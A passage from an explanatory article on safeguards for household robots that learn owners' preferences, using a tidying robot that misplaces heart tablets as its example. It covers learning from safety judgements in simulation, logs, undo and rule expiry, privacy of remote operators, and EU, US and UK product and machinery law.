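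A more recent method also collects people's reasons. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people judge pairs of clips from a simulator that the program has learned. They first say whether each clip is safe, and choose the one they like better only if both are. An answer based on safety counts for more than one based on taste, and if several dangers are involved, the most serious one determines the weight. The owner of the tidying robot could take a few seconds to reject a clip of tablets going into a low drawer, and the robot would treat her answer as a judgement about safety rather than taste.

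Someone still has to think of including medicine in the simulation, and the clip has to show the danger. An owner may well approve if the clip shows a tidy kitchen with no child in it. Tian and colleagues also warn that simulators struggle with complicated physics and rare events, and they want simulated failures to supplement real ones. The safety check could provide some of the real ones by saving each plan it blocks as an example of what not to do. These examples would teach the robot the manufacturer's limits, but it would still have to learn the owner's.

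### Log, undo and expiry

If every other safeguard fails, the owner needs to find the tablets quickly and stop the same thing from happening again. The robot's log should record what it moved, where, and which lessons led to the decision. Owners are unlikely to read 40 entries a day, so the robot should message them only about unusual objects and keep the other entries in case something goes missing.

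An undo function has to reverse the robot's action and remove the lesson behind it. If the owner only puts the tablets back, the robot may return them to the drawer the next evening. How easily a lesson can be removed depends on how the robot learns. A robot that estimates weights from a few saved answers can delete one and recalculate. In the earlier mug example, deleting the owner's mistaken second answer would raise the robot's estimate of the probability that she was careful from 0.25 back to 0.57. Removing a lesson is harder if a large model has trained on a recording, and the manufacturer may have to go back to a version saved before the lesson.

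Learned rules could expire unless someone renews them. This would help with rules that suited a temporary situation, such as an illness, but an owner with 50 rules that each last 90 days would have to renew about four a week. The robot could instead renew a rule whenever it follows the rule and nobody objects, although silence is weak evidence of approval. Letting "put letters in the drawer" lapse would only leave some letters on the counter, but prohibitions shouldn't expire, because a child could be harmed if "never move medicine" lapsed.

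These three safeguards are mostly proposals when it comes to learned preferences, and researchers have tested the others in very different settings.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may teach and what lessons can change | Proposal, although Yang et al. showed that users can demonstrate limits of their own |
| Asking when a mistake would cost more than a question | Tests with text and in simulation |
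| Conformal prediction | Tests with robots, with a guarantee that depends on stable conditions |
| Leaving objects alone | Tests with invented users |
| Previews | Tests in which people taught robots skills |
| Safety training | Tests in dangerous scenes, where failures remained |
| Learning from simulated dangers | Simulation |
| Log, undo and expiry of learned preferences | Proposal |

None of these tests combined all the safeguards. Together, they might work less well than the separate results suggest, because the question, the preview and the message about unusual objects all rely on the attention of the same person, who may be asleep or at work.

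### Recordings and remote operators

A robot that recognises heart tablets also learns that someone in the house has a heart condition. Most of the safeguards require the robot to collect such private information, and a log explaining each decision would record the household's life in unusual detail.

Small models can keep some of this at home. APOLLO's small model runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. For the invented rooms, though, Collin and Ayub ran the language model on two data-centre graphics processors, which households don't normally have, so a commercial version would probably send difficult cases to a remote server. These might include the medicine, since the robot is most likely to be unsure about things it rarely sees.

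When a 1X employee takes over a NEO, Sandoval writes, the operator can see whatever the robot does in the house, and the company records the session for future learning. An operator might have noticed the tablets and left them where they were, but the household would give up some privacy in exchange for that judgement. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, over a third of the 21 participants raised concerns about security or trust when they imagined a robot watering plants or fetching the mail. One participant didn't want a stranger to see their packages and possibly their address. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill parent, some participants preferred a remote operator to an autonomous robot because they wanted a human involved.

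Yang and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred that operators see filtered video. A filter could blur faces, letters and screens, but if it also blurs the label on a box, the operator can't tell tablets from mints. The owner could decide what operators may see in each room and during each task, and a light on the robot could show when an operator is connected.

Deleting a recording may not delete what the company's models learned from it. The owner should therefore be able to decide separately whether a lesson may train her own robot and whether it may train everyone else's, preferably before the company makes the recording.

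### What the law requires

ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, treats incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do. A revision widens the standard's scope to service robots in general. Following the standard is voluntary, but doing so can help a manufacturer show that it has met its legal duties.

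The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines whose behaviour evolves after sale. Manufacturers must assess the hazards that could arise as a machine evolves in the ways they intend. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety software's decisions and keep it for a year. An owner who modifies a robot for her own use doesn't take on the manufacturer's duties.

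These requirements resemble several of the safeguards above, but they may not apply to every household robot. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. This exclusion probably applies to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it is less clear whether it applies to a humanoid that folds laundry and also looks after people.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. AI in a machine counts as high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines need this assessment if they use self-evolving machine learning for safety functions. A robot that learns only where to put letters, and relies on fixed software for safety, would therefore probably not be high-risk. One that learns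 which objects are safe to move might be.

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have logs and human oversight. If they keep learning after sale, developers must also guard against feedback loops, such as a robot learning from the results of its own tidying. Changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed in advance don't require a new assessment. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

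Consumer law provides some of these safeguards. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, lists a product's evolving and learning functions among the factors to consider when judging its safety. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after sale while they still control the product, for example through software updates.

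Other countries mostly rely on general rules. In the United States, most consumer products need no government approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard, but it has no special provisions for products that learn. In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 requires courts to consider when the producer supplied the product. If a British family's robot learned to put tablets in a low drawer six months after they bought it, the family would probably have to argue that the robot was already defective when it arrived because it could so easily learn such a rule.
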